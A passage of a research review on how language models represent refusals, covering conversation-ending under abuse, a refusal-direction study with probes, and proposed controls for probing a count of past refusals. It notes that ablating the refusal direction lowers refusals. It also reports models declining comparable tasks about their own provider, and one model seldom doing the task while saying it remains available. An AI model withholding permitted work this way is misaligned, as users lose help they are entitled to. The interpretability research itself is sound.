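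The curve looks like a response to a threshold, but the user's language also became harsher at every turn, so the last message alone might have been enough to make the model end the conversation. In a small comparison on two of the tasks, the user stayed frustrated for five turns without insulting the model. The model ended 1 of these 64 conversations, compared with 11 of the 96 that escalated to abuse. This suggests the number of turns isn't the main cause, although the wording of the two versions differed in several ways.

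The models also varied a great deal in how often they declared a conversation over. At the fifth turn, Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in half of its conversations, while four others, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, never did. Fable 5 always said it was still available but did some work on the task in only 7 of 48 replies. Models that declared a conversation over didn't reliably stick to that decision. Guey and colleagues continued the four conversations that a model had declared over at the fourth turn, and the model refused unconditionally again at the fifth in only one of them. These models had no tool for ending a chat, so the results concern what they wrote.

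### Refusals that follow the topic

*State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (Lee, 2025) qualitatively analyses one 86-turn conversation with one model. The model readily evaluated other companies and institutions but repeatedly declined comparable tasks about its own provider and that provider's policies. Readers might take the title to mean that a model carries a state built up from its refusals, but the paper's evidence is limited to this conversation.

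Lee describes the tendency to refuse with a logistic function,

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(A - C)}}$$

where $A$ is the pressure from policies and context, $C$ is the model's competence at the task and $\beta$ sets how sharply the tendency responds to the difference. Lee infers both quantities from the conversation and doesn't identify them with anything inside the network. The paper makes no claim about causes or other models, and leaves replication to future work.

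We can't separate the effect of earlier refusals from the effect of the topic using a single conversation, because a model with no memory of its refusals could produce the same pattern if it always declined questions about its provider. Lee could test whether history matters by asking the same question in many conversations, after different numbers of refusals.

### The direction for refusing now

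Researchers know more about how models represent the decision to refuse the current request than about how they represent earlier refusals. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in a model's activations mediates refusal. Removing that direction makes a model refuse less, and adding it makes the model refuse requests it would otherwise answer.

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined whether models use the same direction when they lack the knowledge to answer and when answering would be unsafe. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts on matching topics. In each set, the model should refuse one prompt for lack of knowledge and another for safety, and answer two similar prompts. For example, the two prompts it should refuse might ask about finding the phone number of a fictional person and of a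 real private individual.

For each kind of refusal, they computed the average difference

$$d_\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[h_\ell(x_i^{\text{refuse}}) - h_\ell(x_i^{\text{answer}})\right]$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ on the last token of the prompt. The model hasn't written anything at that point, so $d_\ell$ concerns a decision it is about to make.

Son and colleagues tested three models, each before and after extra training on refusals. In the layer where the two directions were most alike, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79. The team also reports that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto the line halfway between them, which the team treats as the shared part. These projections are weaker evidence than they sound, because they follow from the cosine similarity by the formula $\sqrt{(1 + \cos\theta)/2}$ and would be 0.71 even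 if the two directions were perpendicular.

Son and colleagues also found that a probe trained to recognise safety refusals recognised knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, while a probe trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy. The part specific to knowledge refusals stayed weak through most of the network and became pronounced in the last layers. They conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies its reason. Steering along either direction generally made the models refuse more harmless prompts, but the effect was much larger in Llama than in Gemma.

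Each of these prompts was a single message. Son and colleagues acknowledge that earlier dialogue can influence later refusals, but they leave multi-turn conversations to future work.

### Refusing and having refused

A decision to refuse now and a record of past refusals can vary independently, as four simple cases show.

| Earlier refusals | Current request | Refuse now? | Refusals to remember |
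|---|---|---|---|
| None | A weather forecast | No | 0 |
| None | A threatening message | Yes | 0 |
| Two | A weather forecast | No | 2 |
| Two | A threatening message | Yes | 2 |

In the third case, the refusal direction should be weak even though the model has refused twice. If a rule ends the conversation after three refusals, the model needs a count of its earlier refusals when the next harmful request arrives, and the direction for refusing now doesn't provide that count.

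The cache may still hold traces of the earlier decisions, but the model can also use attention to detect the refusals from their wording in the transcript. In Anthropic's apps, a user can switch to another model partway through a conversation. The new model didn't make the earlier decisions, so it can detect the refusals only by processing the transcript.

Researchers could test whether a model treats its own refusals differently from another model's by giving it two versions of the same conversation. One would contain refusals it would have written itself, and the other would contain equally firm refusals in another model's wording. If it applies the rule equally well in both versions, it probably recognises refusals from their meaning and needs no special trace of having made the decision.

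### What a probe for past refusals would have to rule out

A linear probe could seem to find a count of refusals even if the model doesn't keep one. Phrases such as "I can't help with that" appear once per refusal, and the probe could add up the traces they leave in the model's activations. One control is to include refusals that the model didn't make, such as those in a conversation with another assistant that the user pasted in. A history with two real refusals and one quoted refusal would contain as many of these phrases as a history with one real and two quoted, but a count of the model's own refusals should be two in the first and one in the second.

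The refused requests can also reveal the number of refusals, since a conversation with three refusals usually contains three alarming messages. In Jordan's smaller experiment, some requests were refused in some attempts and answered in others. These made up between 1.9% and 15.0% of the refused requests, depending on the model. Researchers could use such requests to build pairs of histories in which the user's messages are identical and only the model's replies differ. They would also have to match the length, as in the test with sent emails and saved drafts, because refusals tend to be shorter than answers.

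The probe might also pick up how inclined the model is to refuse the current request. Jordan's results make this a serious risk, because a past refusal can change that inclination in opposite directions in different models. Researchers should therefore compare histories that leave the model equally likely to refuse the next request, for example by making that request plainly harmless. They should also test the probe on knowledge refusals, where the model said it didn't know something. A rule about misuse shouldn't count these, but the two kinds of refusal share much of their representation.

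A probe that only separates "none" from "some" has found whether the model has refused, not how many times. To find a count, it has to distinguish one, two and three refusals among the same number of exchanges, regardless of where the refusals occur. If it can, and the model has been told to end the conversation after its third refusal, raising the represented count by one should make the model end the conversation after its second. The model should still answer a request for the weather, whereas steering along the ordinary refusal direction would probably make it refuse that too.
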